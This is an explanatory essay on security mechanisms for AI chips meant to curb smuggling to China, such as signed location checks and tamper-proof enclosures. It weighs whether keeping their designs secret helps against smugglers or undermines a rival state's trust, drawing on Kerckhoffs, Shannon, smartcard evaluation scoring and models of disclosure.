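# Secret or open design for AI chip security mechanisms: stopping smugglers and earning a rival state's trust

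## Chip mechanisms and the two groups they must convince

A chip security mechanism, or chip mechanism for short, is hardware, software or firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls a device) on or around an AI chip that reports or limits where or how someone uses the chip. The United States government wants such mechanisms because it forbids the sale of the best American AI chips to China, and smugglers get some of them there anyway. Some researchers hope that states that distrust one another could also use the mechanisms to check that each is keeping an agreement about AI. Keeping a mechanism's design secret may make it harder for smugglers to defeat, but a foreign government has reason to refuse a device whose workings it cannot see.

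### Why governments control the chips, and how smugglers divert them

AI chips are processors that carry out many calculations in parallel. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs) built for data centres, and the leading designer is the American company Nvidia. Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives three reasons why governments that want to control AI start with chips. Training a large model takes buildings and electricity that outsiders can detect, a government can deny someone a chip far more easily than an idea or a dataset, and calculations can be counted. Production is also concentrated. *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that one Taiwanese company made over 90 percent of the world's advanced semiconductors in 2023.

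The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the American restrictions, which date from October 2022. Brian Mast chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, which is responsible for export controls. In the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act* (2026), he gave a military reason for the restrictions, saying the country needs confidence that exported chips "don't end up in the hands of the Chinese military".

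Diversion usually runs through a third country. Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, explained how it works in Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. A distributor or shell company in, say, Malaysia imports the GPUs legally, relabels them, ships them to China, and disappears. A shipment may contain a handful of GPUs or 10,000 that go straight into data centre racks. According to Lowyat.NET's *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*, Bloomberg recently found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre. The manufacturer, Gigabyte, confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia.

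Nobody has a firm total for smuggled chips. Transformer cites a Financial Times investigation that put the flow at a billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips in three months. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in 2025 that there was no evidence of any diversion. By October 2026, Infobae reports, the company was instead saying that the amount authorities and journalists had found was insignificant, which is easier to defend. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commerce Department began to require licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion.

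An export licence covers the sale of a chip, but BIS has few people to check what happens afterwards across many countries. A chip that kept reporting after delivery would solve only part of this problem, because a Chinese company can also rent time on a chip that never leaves Singapore. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* separates three things an exporter might verify: where a chip is, who is using it, and what for. Most current proposals deal with location.

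### What a mechanism consists of

Five parts recur in the proposals, though few designs have all of them.

- **An identity key.** This is a secret number stored in the chip. The chip uses it to sign messages, and anyone who holds the matching public key can confirm that the signature came from that chip and no other. James Petrie, a compute security expert at the Future of Life Institute, told Transformer that Nvidia's own documentation shows the key that location checks need already sitting in its processors.
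- **Firmware.** It receives a request and assembles the answer. Since manufacturers can update firmware after sale, a mechanism that needs only new firmware can reach chips already in use.
- **A security processor.** A small, separate circuit guards the key and checks the firmware before it runs. Engineers call the component at the bottom of this chain of checks the root of trust, because every later check presupposes that it works.
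- **A physical enclosure.** It makes the chip hard to open, or leaves traces when someone has opened it, or erases the key.
- **A server.** It sits somewhere the verifier controls, and compares the chip's report with what the report ought to be.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring service for data centres, shows most of these parts at work. Nvidia's technical introduction to the service describes an agent, a small program that the owner installs on the computers hosting the GPUs. The agent collects measurements of each GPU's configuration, which the GPU signs with certificates that trace back to Nvidia's root of trust. A signed statement like this about a chip's identity or the software it runs is called an attestation. The agent sends the signed measurements to a remote Nvidia server, which compares them with reference values that Nvidia generates when it builds the firmware and returns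 a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence repeats the check daily or on demand. It can attest only Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, and it monitors the older Hopper chips without that check. The agent only reads data, so the tool does not limit what a chip can do.

Ansari describes another design for limiting chips, proposed by Petrie and colleagues. It would add a guarantee processor, a small separate processor in the same tamper-proof enclosure as the AI chip. All instructions and data entering or leaving the chip would pass through this processor, so it could count calculations and check whether the chip's owner was following agreed rules. Nobody has published a working prototype, and nobody knows how much this would slow the chip down.

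### Timing a signed reply

The delay-based location check is the simplest mechanism to follow from end to end, and Congress has had it in view from early on. It needs a landmark server, a trusted machine at a known place. The server sends the chip a fresh random number and starts a clock. The chip signs the number with its identity key and sends it back. The server verifies the signature and stops the clock. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the round trip took time *t*, the chip's distance *d* from the server cannot exceed

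*d* ≤ *c* × *t* / 2,

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and the division by two accounts for the signal going out and coming back. A round trip of 10 milliseconds puts the chip within 1,500 kilometres. Light in optical fibre covers only about 200,000 kilometres per second, which shrinks the bound to about 1,000 kilometres. The smaller figure is safe only if the signal really did travel by fibre the whole way. The larger one holds whatever the smuggler does to the cables.

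Suppose the chip is meant to be in Kuala Lumpur, where the server is. Shanghai is roughly 3,700 kilometres away, so a signed reply from a chip there would take at least about 25 milliseconds, and a reply after 10 rules Shanghai out. A reply after 60 milliseconds is inconclusive, because the chip could be in Shanghai or next door on a congested network. Every millisecond the chip spends computing its signature adds 150 kilometres to the outer bound, so accuracy depends on fast firmware and nearby servers. Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology puts the best attainable accuracy at about 20 miles, according to a third-hand account in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is easily enough to distinguish Malaysia from China, though not to distinguish two neighbouring data centres.

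Satellite positioning is an alternative, but its signals often fail to penetrate the walls of data centres and an attacker can fake them, as AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains.

Critics whom CSIS cites object that a smuggler could also fool the timing check with relays, virtual private networks or artificial delays. But a relay near the server still has to fetch the signature from the real chip, so it can't shorten the response time, and an added delay only makes the chip look farther away. To make the chip look closer, the smuggler would have to extract its identity key, through a firmware flaw or by opening the chip, and load the key into a stand-in near the server. The security processor and the enclosure are there to prevent this. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, which favours the checks, acknowledges that firmware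 versions are easier to fool than tamper-proof hardware would be, but points out that a smuggler supplying a large data centre would have to fake the location of thousands of chips. How reassuring that is depends on whether faking each chip's location takes fresh effort.

A missing reply is harder to deal with. Some data centres have no outside connection, for security reasons, and big operators rarely run every chip they own, so CSIS is right that a missing reply does not prove diversion. Someone then has to check in person, or the rules have to require chips to reply periodically.

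Cost is a minor obstacle. Transformer reports an IAPS estimate that the firmware update might cost under a million dollars. Running 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each per year, would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on Nvidia's H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out.

### The position in December 2026

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. According to CSIS, the original bill required location verification within 180 days, followed by a study of further mechanisms, such as tamper protection, that the government could make compulsory within two years. A July 2025 draft published by the House Rules Committee (2025) named the timing check with a landmark server as one acceptable method, alongside on-site audits and certified inventories, so the bill never depended on any single device. The House Foreign Affairs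 Committee approved it on 26 March 2026, by 42 votes to 0 according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga, the bill's House sponsor.

By November the Act was part of the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill*. On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last lawmaker whose consent negotiators needed to include it in the final text that both chambers would vote on. Eastland reported this in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, citing unnamed participants who expected the text within days. The version under negotiation would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

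The Chip Security Act would not require a kill switch, a function that lets someone other than the owner disable the chip. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill forbids kill switches. But the sentence it quotes only bars reading the Act "as requiring" one, so a manufacturer would still be free to add one.

On 30 November 2026, before Congress had acted, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds (specialist companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Customers will use the tool to verify the identity and location of their GPUs when BIS audits them. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 GPUs, though Voltgrid News notes that no outsider has checked this figure. The company gave no starting date for the requirement and, according to TechRadar's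 *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, has not disclosed any penalty for customers that refuse. Nvidia's technical introduction to the tool explains the integrity check in some detail but describes no timed reply, so the requirement doesn't show that Nvidia has a working delay-based check across the fleet. It is still a considerable change for a company whose industry association, as recently as March, called the Act's requirements untested and possibly unworkable.

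### From smuggling to agreements between rivals

Suppose that two rival states agreed to limit the size of the models they train. Each would want to know how many advanced chips the other had, where they were, and how much computing they had done. Identity keys and location checks partly answer the first two questions. Answering the third also requires attestation of the software a chip runs, a trustworthy count of its calculations, and perhaps a guarantee processor. Researchers use the term "mutual verification" for an arrangement in which each party can check the other's compliance. Those who see export-control mechanisms as a step towards mutual verification expect that it could reuse some of the same parts and the experience engineers gain from building them, and that the hardware would be in place by the time anyone negotiates.

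Ansari gives the best reason to start early, which is that a government that waited for a treaty could start too late. He rates 20 kinds of mechanism by how close they are to use, and finds that those a treaty would need most, such as counting calculations on the chip and enforcing limits in hardware, are among the least developed. One estimate he cites is 18 months to four years for development and another four years for wide deployment. He also gives a reason to doubt that an early start will be enough. Chip manufacturing is now concentrated enough to make it possible to put a mechanism into nearly every advanced chip, but that concentration may not last.

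Lawmakers already show signs of shifting their attention from where chips are towards how they are used. The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade association, complains in Dataquest's *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act* that a version of the bill raised the possibility of "workload verification methods", which would concern the tasks a chip performs. Infobae reports that Bill Foster, a Democratic co-sponsor, plans a stricter bill for 2027 that would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating.

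But a treaty changes who has to trust the mechanism. Under export controls, the American government orders the mechanism and an American company builds it to stop smugglers, meaning anyone who diverts chips to a forbidden buyer and may tamper with the mechanism to hide it, with or without a state's help. Smugglers have to believe that tampering will fail or cost too much. Under mutual verification, the mechanism would sit in chips that a rival state owns and relies on, and that state would have to believe that it reports what the agreement requires and does nothing else. China has already accused Nvidia of hiding backdoors in chips made for the Chinese market.

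Four premises turn these two audiences into a dilemma.

1. Secrecy makes a mechanism harder to defeat. A smuggler who does not know how it works has to find out before attacking it.
2. A rival state accepts only what it can inspect. Assurances from the country that designed the mechanism will not do.
3. One design cannot satisfy both. Whatever the rival state learns by inspecting the mechanism, smugglers can learn too, perhaps from the rival state itself.
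4. The first choice persists. If governments and chipmakers begin with a secret design in order to stop smuggling, they cannot simply open it, or replace it with an open one, when a treaty comes within reach.

If all four are true, a government that chooses secrecy now gives up mutual verification later, even if it doesn't intend to. The argument depends on all four. For instance, if the first were false, a government would have no reason to choose secrecy. If the fourth were false, it could keep its designs secret while smuggling is the main worry and open them when it wants a treaty.

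## What can be kept secret, and what openness means

A chipmaker can decide separately whether to publish or hide at least five things about a mechanism, although the four premises treat the whole mechanism as either secret or open. These things differ in how much a smuggler gains by learning one of them once. Learning a secret that only one chip holds gives the smuggler that chip, but learning one shared by every chip of a design may lead to a class break, an attack that, once found, works on all of them.

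### Five secrets

| What the maker withholds | Where it sits | What one leak exposes | Replacing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chip's own key | In that chip | That chip | Difficult for a key in permanent fuses |
| The logic (circuits and firmware) | In every chip | Every chip of the design | New firmware, or a new chip for the circuits |
| The physical layout and tamper sensors | In every chip or enclosure | Every chip, though the attacker must still open each one | New hardware |
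| The rules for judging reports | On the verifier's server | Every chip that the server watches | A change of settings |
| The mechanism's existence | In every chip | Every chip that carries it | Impossible |

Some secrets would endanger many chips if they leaked. A manufacturer uses a root key to vouch for the keys in all its chips, so a thief who had the root key could vouch for fakes. Shared firmware can be another such secret. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) considers an enclosure that destroys a chip's key when someone damages it. Without the key, the chip cannot decrypt the firmware it needs to run. But a smuggler with one working copy of that firmware could revive every chip disabled this way, and one rogue employee at the manufacturer could supply it.

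A smuggler who obtains a leaked design still has to find a flaw in it. The leak alone removes the protection only if that protection consisted entirely of the smuggler not knowing the design. Engineers call this kind of protection security through obscurity.

Leaked drawings of the tamper sensors would help a smuggler only partly. They save him the research on every later chip, but someone with the right tools still has to open each one. Petrie and Aarne therefore require protection against attacks that leave the hardware closed, because those can be repeated across many chips. They require resistance to attacks that open the hardware, along with either traces of the tampering or a response that disables the chip.

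Cargo security has a precedent for hiding the mechanism's existence. *New Tamper-Indicating Seals* (Johnston, Warner and colleagues, 2006) describes "traps", seals placed inside a container so that nothing on the outside shows that anyone is checking. A law like the Chip Security Act would make its mechanism public, so only a second, covert mechanism could work this way. An owner who found one could reasonably call it a backdoor, a hidden function that gives someone access or control the owner has not agreed to.

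### Kerckhoffs's principle and captured equipment

The classic rule against relying on a secret design comes from Auguste Kerckhoffs's *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), which lists six requirements for a cipher that an army could use in the field. The second is that the system must not require secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. This applies to the material part of the system (tables, codebooks, machines), not to the key. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without written notes and change it when they like.

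His reason was that an army that gave the equipment to many people could lose it in any engagement, even if no clerk ever took a bribe. He wanted the French army to replace its codebook with a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries were free to copy.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) put the rule into mathematics. Shannon defined a cipher as a family of reversible transformations *T*₁, *T*₂, …, *T*ₘ, each with a probability of being chosen. The key is the number *i* that picks one of them, and it turns the message *M* into the cryptogram

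*E* = *T*ᵢ*M*.

Shannon assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used", including every possible message transformation and the probability of each, but not which key *i* is in use. He called this assumption pessimistic and therefore safe, and realistic in the long run, because a designer must expect the enemy to find out how the system works.

Codebreakers often don't know which cipher they face, and Shannon counted the choice of cipher as part of the key. If three types are equally likely, not knowing which one is in use adds log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits, while an ordinary modern key has 128 bits. By this measure, a secret design is a short key that every user shares. Shannon also noted that a system with only one possible key provides no secrecy, because anyone who knows the system can undo it.

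A smuggled chip is captured equipment in Kerckhoffs's sense, and the smuggler can study it for months and buy more if it breaks. Kerckhoffs also distinguished a brief exchange between a few people, for which many ingenious tricks are good enough, from a system that a whole army uses indefinitely and whose users can't change their conventions at will. Chips that stay in service for years in many countries are much closer to the army's system.

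Kerckhoffs's officer carries the key in his head, so an enemy who captures the equipment does not capture the key. A chip lacks this protection because it has to carry its key inside it. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire* that people often forget the requirement that the key be replaceable, and a key in permanent fuses does not meet it. The cryptography of a chip mechanism can therefore fully satisfy the second requirement and still depend on a physical barrier around the key.

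The principle limits what a designer may rely on, but does not require anyone to publish a design. A chipmaker can build a mechanism as though smugglers had the drawings, then keep the drawings secret anyway for whatever extra delay that provides. Still, reliance on secrecy has declined even where it was strongest. The US National Security Agency resisted open cipher designs for decades but, as Cryptosmith's *Security Design Principles* notes, now encrypts classified information with a public cipher, the Advanced Encryption Standard.

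### Physical protection, where there may be no key

Whether the principle also covers the barrier depends on whether the barrier contains anything like a key. The best-studied comparison is with seals, which record that someone got in but don't keep anyone out. In *Tamper-Indicating Seals*, Johnston (2006), who then led a team that tested seals at Los Alamos National Laboratory, counts it as a convenience that they have no combinations or keys to keep track of. But in Shannon's terms, an ordinary seal is close to a family with one member, because anyone who understands one seal understands the others of its kind, apart from a serial number.

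His team examined 244 kinds of seal in detail and defeated all of them, removing and resealing each kind without detection. The fastest attack on each kind took one practised person with low-tech tools a median of 43 seconds. Expensive seals did hardly better, with attack time rising by about 0.3 seconds for each extra dollar of price. Thinking of the successful attack took a median of 12 minutes, though becoming good at it often took much longer, so secrecy about how the seals worked could not have delayed the team much. However, the seals were simple devices, and a modern chip enclosure should take far longer to understand. Johnston (2001), in *Tamper-indicating seals for nuclear disarmament and hazardous waste management*, also found that few of the seals seemed designed with disarmament in mind.

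Specialists disagree about how much security should rely on secrecy. Johnston (2008), in *Physical Security Maxims*, applies Shannon's rule to physical security and warns against depending on long-term secrets. He calls his maxims tongue-in-cheek but right 80 to 90 percent of the time, a practitioner's judgement rather than a measurement. Makers of secure hardware mostly do rely on secrecy. Petrie and Aarne found four devices with the top rating under FIPS 140, the American certification for cryptographic hardware, but little public information about how any of them resists tampering. They think hardware designers commonly resort to obscurity because attackers have more of an advantage in hardware than in cryptography.

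Johnston and colleagues' own remedy was a seal with a key. Their Time Trap, a prototype with $8 of parts, picks a random secret number from 1 to 65,535 each time someone switches it on. Every minute it computes a two-letter code from that number and the time, but displays nothing. When a sensor detects that the container is open, the seal erases the number within microseconds and permanently displays the time of opening and the code for that minute. An inspector who knows the number can check the code, but an intruder can't work out what the display should show when the inspector later opens the container.

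Knowing the algorithm helps the intruder very little. Each of the code's two letters comes from a set of 13, so there are 169 possible codes, and about 400 of the 65,535 possible secret numbers produce the same code. An intruder who understands the algorithm and has seen one code therefore has about a 0.25 percent chance of guessing the secret number, which is lower than the 0.59 percent chance of guessing the right code blindly.

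This satisfies Kerckhoffs's principle, but only once a sensor has noticed the intruder. If the sensor responds to light, someone who knows that can try working in the dark. To make this harder, Johnston and colleagues' seal can read up to 14 additional sensors in a constantly changing random order, and it sets its alarm levels from the light, voltage and temperature it measures when it starts. An intruder with the full design would still have to guess the order and the alarm levels, though there are far fewer possibilities than for a cryptographic key.

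A sensor mesh can come closer to having a real key. Petrie and Aarne describe an enclosure with a conductive mesh in its wall, whose electrical properties differ slightly from one unit to the next. The chip derives its secret key from measurements of the mesh, so cutting the mesh spoils the key. Engineers call such a component a physically unclonable function (PUF). *ZTEE*, by Flashbots, a research organisation that works on secure hardware for cryptocurrency systems, lists three requirements for a PUF: no factory can make two alike, any attempt to read its structure destroys it, and it varies enough that nobody can guess the key.

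With such a mesh, a maker could publish the design and keep only each unit's measurements secret. But deriving the key from them may take seconds, too slow to stop some attacks, and the key then travels along wires where a fine probe might read it. The spacing of the conductors and the speed of the response are the same in every unit, so they must be good enough to stop an attacker who knows them. Kerckhoffs's principle therefore applies to the enclosure only to the extent that variation between units protects it.

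### Four grades of openness

The lowest grade of openness is a documented interface. The maker explains which requests the mechanism accepts, what its signed replies contain and how to check them, but keeps its inner workings secret. Nvidia's technical introduction to Fleet Intelligence roughly fits this grade. Outsiders can tell whether the replies match the documentation, but they cannot learn what else the chip does.

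An inspectable design is one the maker shows to named parties under agreed conditions but does not publish. Everyone else has to take those parties' word for what they found. This arrangement suits the industry's habit of keeping designs private. Flashbots reports that the Common Criteria, the standard for evaluating almost all secure hardware, explicitly rewards a design for not being public.

Anyone can read and test a published design, but a chip's design exists in several forms, and a maker may publish only some of them. Engineers write the logic as code. Software turns the code into a list of connected gates, and then into the layout, a layered image that the factory prints. The company that wrote the logic can usually publish it, except for parts such as memory controllers that it licenses from others. The layout is harder to publish because it reveals details of the factory's process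 that the factory protects by contract. According to Flashbots, the most advanced process with open files is 130 nanometres, while the best factories work at around 2 nanometres. Even moving from 28 to 130 nanometres can make the same chip 20 times as expensive.

For an AI chip, a published design will probably mean published logic with a closed layout, as in OpenTitan, a partly open security chip. Publication may also be limited to the security processor. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting the guarantee processor in its own block, so that its maker can open that block to outside auditors while keeping the rest of the chip proprietary.

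At the highest grade, outsiders can independently check that the finished chip matches the design. Reading the logic is not enough, because the factory may have built something different. Comparing chips with one another reveals one that differs from the rest but misses a malicious change present in all of them, so inspectors need a trustworthy reference to compare against. The design does not have to be published, since a rival state's engineers could in principle compare a chip with a design shown only to them.

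### Two cases that test the distinctions

Suppose a maker publishes the entire circuit of a security processor, and each chip holds its own secret key. This counts as a published design because the maker withholds only the keys. If a smuggler extracts one key at great expense, only that chip is compromised.

That result depends on where the key came from. Manufacturers commonly generate keys outside the chip and then write them in, which lets them keep copies. If those copies leaked, the whole class would be compromised. Flashbots prefers a chip that makes its own key from electrical noise and stores it in memory that no other circuit can write to. Unique keys also don't protect against a flaw in the circuit. If the flaw lets anyone extract a key easily through software, the same method works on other chips of the same design, which is a class break even though no two chips share a secret.

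A verifier could publish its detection method but hide the threshold for raising an alarm. Hiding the threshold adds little to the timing check. The round trip between a server in Kuala Lumpur and a chip in Shanghai takes at least about 25 milliseconds, so a smuggler who learns that the limit is 20 milliseconds still can't meet it. Secrecy helps more when the verifier is watching for chips that stop replying, because honest operators also switch chips off and the verifier has to tolerate some silence. If it investigates a customer once 10 percent of the customer's chips stop replying, a smuggler who knows that figure can divert 9 percent.

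The hidden figure works like a weak key shared by the whole fleet. With a hundred possible percentages, a smuggler could find it in about seven attempts by halving the range each time, provided that each alarm leads to a visible reaction. But the verifier can change the figure in an afternoon. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, concludes from the second and third requirements that systems should generally have few secrets and make them easy to replace. By that standard, the threshold is a tolerable design secret in an otherwise published method, though a rival state might object that it can't know in advance what will count as suspicious.

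A random draw avoids much of the problem. Shannon let the enemy know the probabilities and hid only the choice. He compared this to game theory, which assumes that an opponent will discover one's strategy. A verifier could likewise announce that each silent chip has a one in 20 chance of being inspected every month, and keep secret only which chips are drawn. A smuggler who had diverted 100 of these chips would have about a 0.6 percent chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of getting through the month unnoticed. A leaked list would spoil only one month's inspections, because the next draw would replace it.

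## How much secrecy adds to the cost of defeating a mechanism

Hardware designers have a better reason than cryptographers to keep their work secret, because they are less able to make an attack infeasible and so have more use for the delay secrecy can add. Adding one bit to a cipher's key doubles the number of keys an attacker must try and makes almost no difference to honest users, so a cryptographer can easily make the key too long for anyone to find by trying every possibility. By contrast, packing the wires of a tamper mesh twice as closely makes the mesh harder to manufacture as well as harder to drill through, and an attacker can overcome the change by buying a finer drill. Differences like this help explain the advantage that Petrie and Aarne think attackers have in hardware.

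IBM and Private Machines sell the four devices with the top FIPS 140 rating, and the tamper protection in these devices is largely secret. Petrie and Aarne know of no public break of the current models, though someone extracted a key from an older IBM model. It is hard to say how much of this record is due to secrecy, because the devices presumably have good sensors too, and a government that had broken one would probably keep quiet about it. Petrie and Aarne think that states can probably defeat even the best enclosures, but they find it hard to estimate what defeating each additional device would cost.

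Secrecy mostly makes an attacker search for longer. In voltage glitching, an attacker replaces a chip's firmware with his own, starts the chip, and disturbs its supply voltage at the exact moment when it checks the firmware's signature. If the timing is right, the chip accepts the firmware it should have rejected. A smuggler who has the design can work out roughly when the check happens instead of finding the moment by trial and error. But chips of the same design run the check at about the same point, so an attacker who finds the right timing once can share it with others.

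### How evaluators score a secret design

Laboratories that certify smartcards under the Common Criteria use a points system to judge how much protection a secret design provides. The European Union's rules are in *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), from its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. An evaluator works out how someone could attack the product and divides the attack into two phases. Identification means finding the attack and showing that it works. Exploitation means repeating it on another device by following the finder's instructions. The evaluator assigns points to each phase for what it requires of the attacker, and the total is the product's score.

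| What the attack requires | Points in identification | Points in exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Time: under an hour / a day / a week / a month / over a month / over four months | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 / 5 / 6 | 0 / 3 / 4 / 6 / 8 / 10 |
| Expertise: layman / proficient / expert / experts in several fields | 0 / 2 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Knowledge of the design: public / restricted / sensitive / critical / critical+ | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 9 | 0 / 2 / 3 / 5 / not feasible |
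| Devices used up or examined: under 10 / under 30 / under 100 / over 100 | 0 / 1 / 2 / 3 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 |
| Equipment: none / standard / specialised / bespoke / several bespoke kinds | 0 / 1 / 3 / 5 / 7 | 0 / 2 / 4 / 6 / 8 |
| Special test devices: public / restricted / sensitive / critical | 0 / 2 / 5 / 9 | does not apply |

A score of 16 to 20 means the product resists attackers with "Basic" potential. The next bands are "Enhanced-Basic" (21 to 24), "Moderate" (25 to 30) and "High" (31 or more). These figures come from the text that European certification authorities endorsed in March 2025. ENISA's web page for the rules, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), lists a final text dated 16 December 2025 as the version that applies. May 2026 slides from GlobalPlatform (2026), an industry body that sets standards for secure chips, still use the same bands.

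The points an attack scores for the knowledge it requires depend on how closely the developer guards that knowledge. The developer shares restricted information with other companies under a non-disclosure agreement. It limits critical information to teams that strictly need it and protects it with strong physical and computer security. Only a few individuals know critical+ information, and outsiders may need the developer's software to make sense of it. Critical+ information scores nine points in identification, which is more than the maximum there for time, expertise or equipment.

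Thiebeauld (2015) gives a worked rating whose points match the current table. The attacker measures a security chip's power consumption and uses statistics to extract its secret key. Finding the attack takes less than a month (3 points), an expert (5), critical knowledge of the design (6) and specialised equipment (3), which makes 17. Repeating it takes less than a day (3), a proficient person (2) and specialised equipment (4), which makes 9. The total is 26, so the chip rates as Moderate. If the design were less secret and nothing else changed, the rating would fall:

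| Design information the attacker needs | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Critical+ | 29 | Moderate |
| Critical | 26 | Moderate |
| Sensitive | 24 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Restricted | 22 | Enhanced-Basic |
| Public | 20 | Basic |

Publishing this design would therefore lower the chip's rating by six points and two bands. In the same table, an attack also gets six points for taking more than four months to find, so evaluators give considerable weight to keeping a design secret.

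The six points are an upper limit, however, because an attacker who can't steal the design may manage without it. Suppose that experts from several fields (7 points) could find the same attack in over a month (5) with the same equipment (3) and no inside information. Identification would then score 15 points instead of 17, for a total of 24. Because the easiest attack determines a product's rating, secrecy would add four points, and the chip would rate as Enhanced-Basic even if the design never leaked.

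A published design can also get the top rating. For example, finding an attack might take an expert (5) more than a month (5) with bespoke equipment (5), and repeating it on each device might take another expert (4) up to a month (6) with equally rare equipment (6). The total is 31, which is High, without any points for secrecy. Most of the protection comes from the work needed to attack each further device. Secrecy rarely adds to that work, because ENISA assumes that whoever finds an attack passes on everything needed to repeat it, so information that scored points in identification scores none in exploitation. If the finder extracts a master key common to all the devices, exploitation scores no points.

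ENISA calls this sharing a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not want to help one another. The weights reflect evaluators' experience and advice from the smartcard industry. They are not amounts of money or measured probabilities, and they were set for smartcards. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2023) is a closer match for an AI chip in a protective enclosure. Its method is similar, and it also counts knowledge of the design and adds up the same two phases.

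### When hiding a design helps

A score for attack potential leaves out any harm that secrecy does to the defender, such as losing outsiders who might have found and reported flaws. In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), the law professor Peter Swire weighed both effects and argued that disclosure improves security when it helps defenders more than attackers. Publishing the route of a troop convoy helps the enemy and almost nobody else. When the code of widely used software is published, attackers may learn little that they couldn't have discovered anyway, and many more people may help repair it.

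Swire also asked when a hidden defence keeps its value. That depends on how well it stops a first attack, how often attackers can try, how much they learn from each attempt, whether they tell one another, and whether the defender can change the defence between attempts. A pit covered with leaves, for example, works well on the first intruder but badly on anyone he warns.

A chip does badly on most of these counts. The smuggler can attack his own chips in private, learn from each failure and sell what he learns. The maker can update the firmware but can't change the circuits. A hidden rule on the verifier's server does better, because the verifier may notice attempts to evade it and can change it the same day.

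Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, asked what follows if disclosure helps attackers and defenders equally. His *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002) considers a large system with many flaws, some easy to find and others very hard, from which testers remove each flaw they find. Suppose that flaw *i* turns up on average *r*ᵢ times per hour of testing. The probability that it survives *t* hours is e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*), so an attacker who starts looking at that point meets surviving flaws at a rate of

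*R* = Σ *r*ᵢ e^(−*r*ᵢ*t*).

When the flaws differ widely in difficulty, this sum is roughly

*R* ≈ *K* / *t*,

where *K* is a constant that reflects how many flaws the system had to begin with. (The approximation works best when the flaws are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, with as many at one in a thousand hours as at one in a million.) Doubling the testing only halves the attacker's success rate, because the easy flaws go first.

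Now suppose that the maker hides the design, and that everyone who lacks it finds flaws *λ* times more slowly. The testers' *t* hours achieve only as much as *t*/*λ* hours did before. An attacker who could see the design would therefore meet flaws at a rate of *λK*/*t*, which is *λ* times as high. But the attacker can't see it either, and he too works *λ* times more slowly, so

*R* ≈ (*λK* / *t*) / *λ* = *K* / *t*.

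The *λ* cancels, so hiding the design doesn't change how long an attacker needs to find a flaw. If *K* is 5 and testers have put in 100,000 hours, an attacker needs about 20,000 hours to find a flaw in the open system. If the design is hidden and *λ* is 10, testing leaves more flaws, and someone who could see the design would need only about 2,000 hours to find one. The attacker can't see it, so he takes ten times as long, which is again about 20,000 hours.

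Anderson treated this symmetry as a baseline. It holds only if there are many flaws, secrecy slows attackers and testers equally, and repairs continue for as long as the attacks do. Each of these assumptions can fail for chip mechanisms.

### Flaws that stay in the chip

Testing lowers the attacker's success rate only if someone repairs the flaws that testers find. Flaws in permanent circuits can't be repaired once manufacturing begins, but smugglers can keep searching for them for years. Secrecy slows the smugglers' search but not that of the maker's own engineers, who have the design.

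Anderson's formula can be adapted to this situation. Let the maker's engineers test for *t*₀ hours before manufacture, and suppose that publishing the design early enough would attract another *t*₁ hours of equally good testing by outsiders. A smuggler's success rate is then

*K* / (*λt*₀) if the design is secret, and *K* / (*t*₀ + *t*₁) if it is public.

Secrecy gives the lower rate whenever *t*₁ is less than (*λ* − 1)*t*₀. If secrecy makes flaws ten times harder to find (*λ* = 10), outsiders would have to contribute more than nine times as much testing as the maker for publication to give the lower rate. If it only doubles the difficulty (*λ* = 2), they would have to contribute more than the maker does. Nobody has published a measurement of *λ* for an AI chip's security mechanism, so either secrecy or publication could give the lower rate.

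If a maker publishes the design only after the chips have shipped, it gives smugglers a *λ*-fold advantage and gets no repairs to those chips' circuits, since *t*₁ is zero for them. Later generations of chips would still benefit. Outside researchers could also report a flaw that a smuggler would keep secret, so that a verifier knows to stop trusting the affected chip model.

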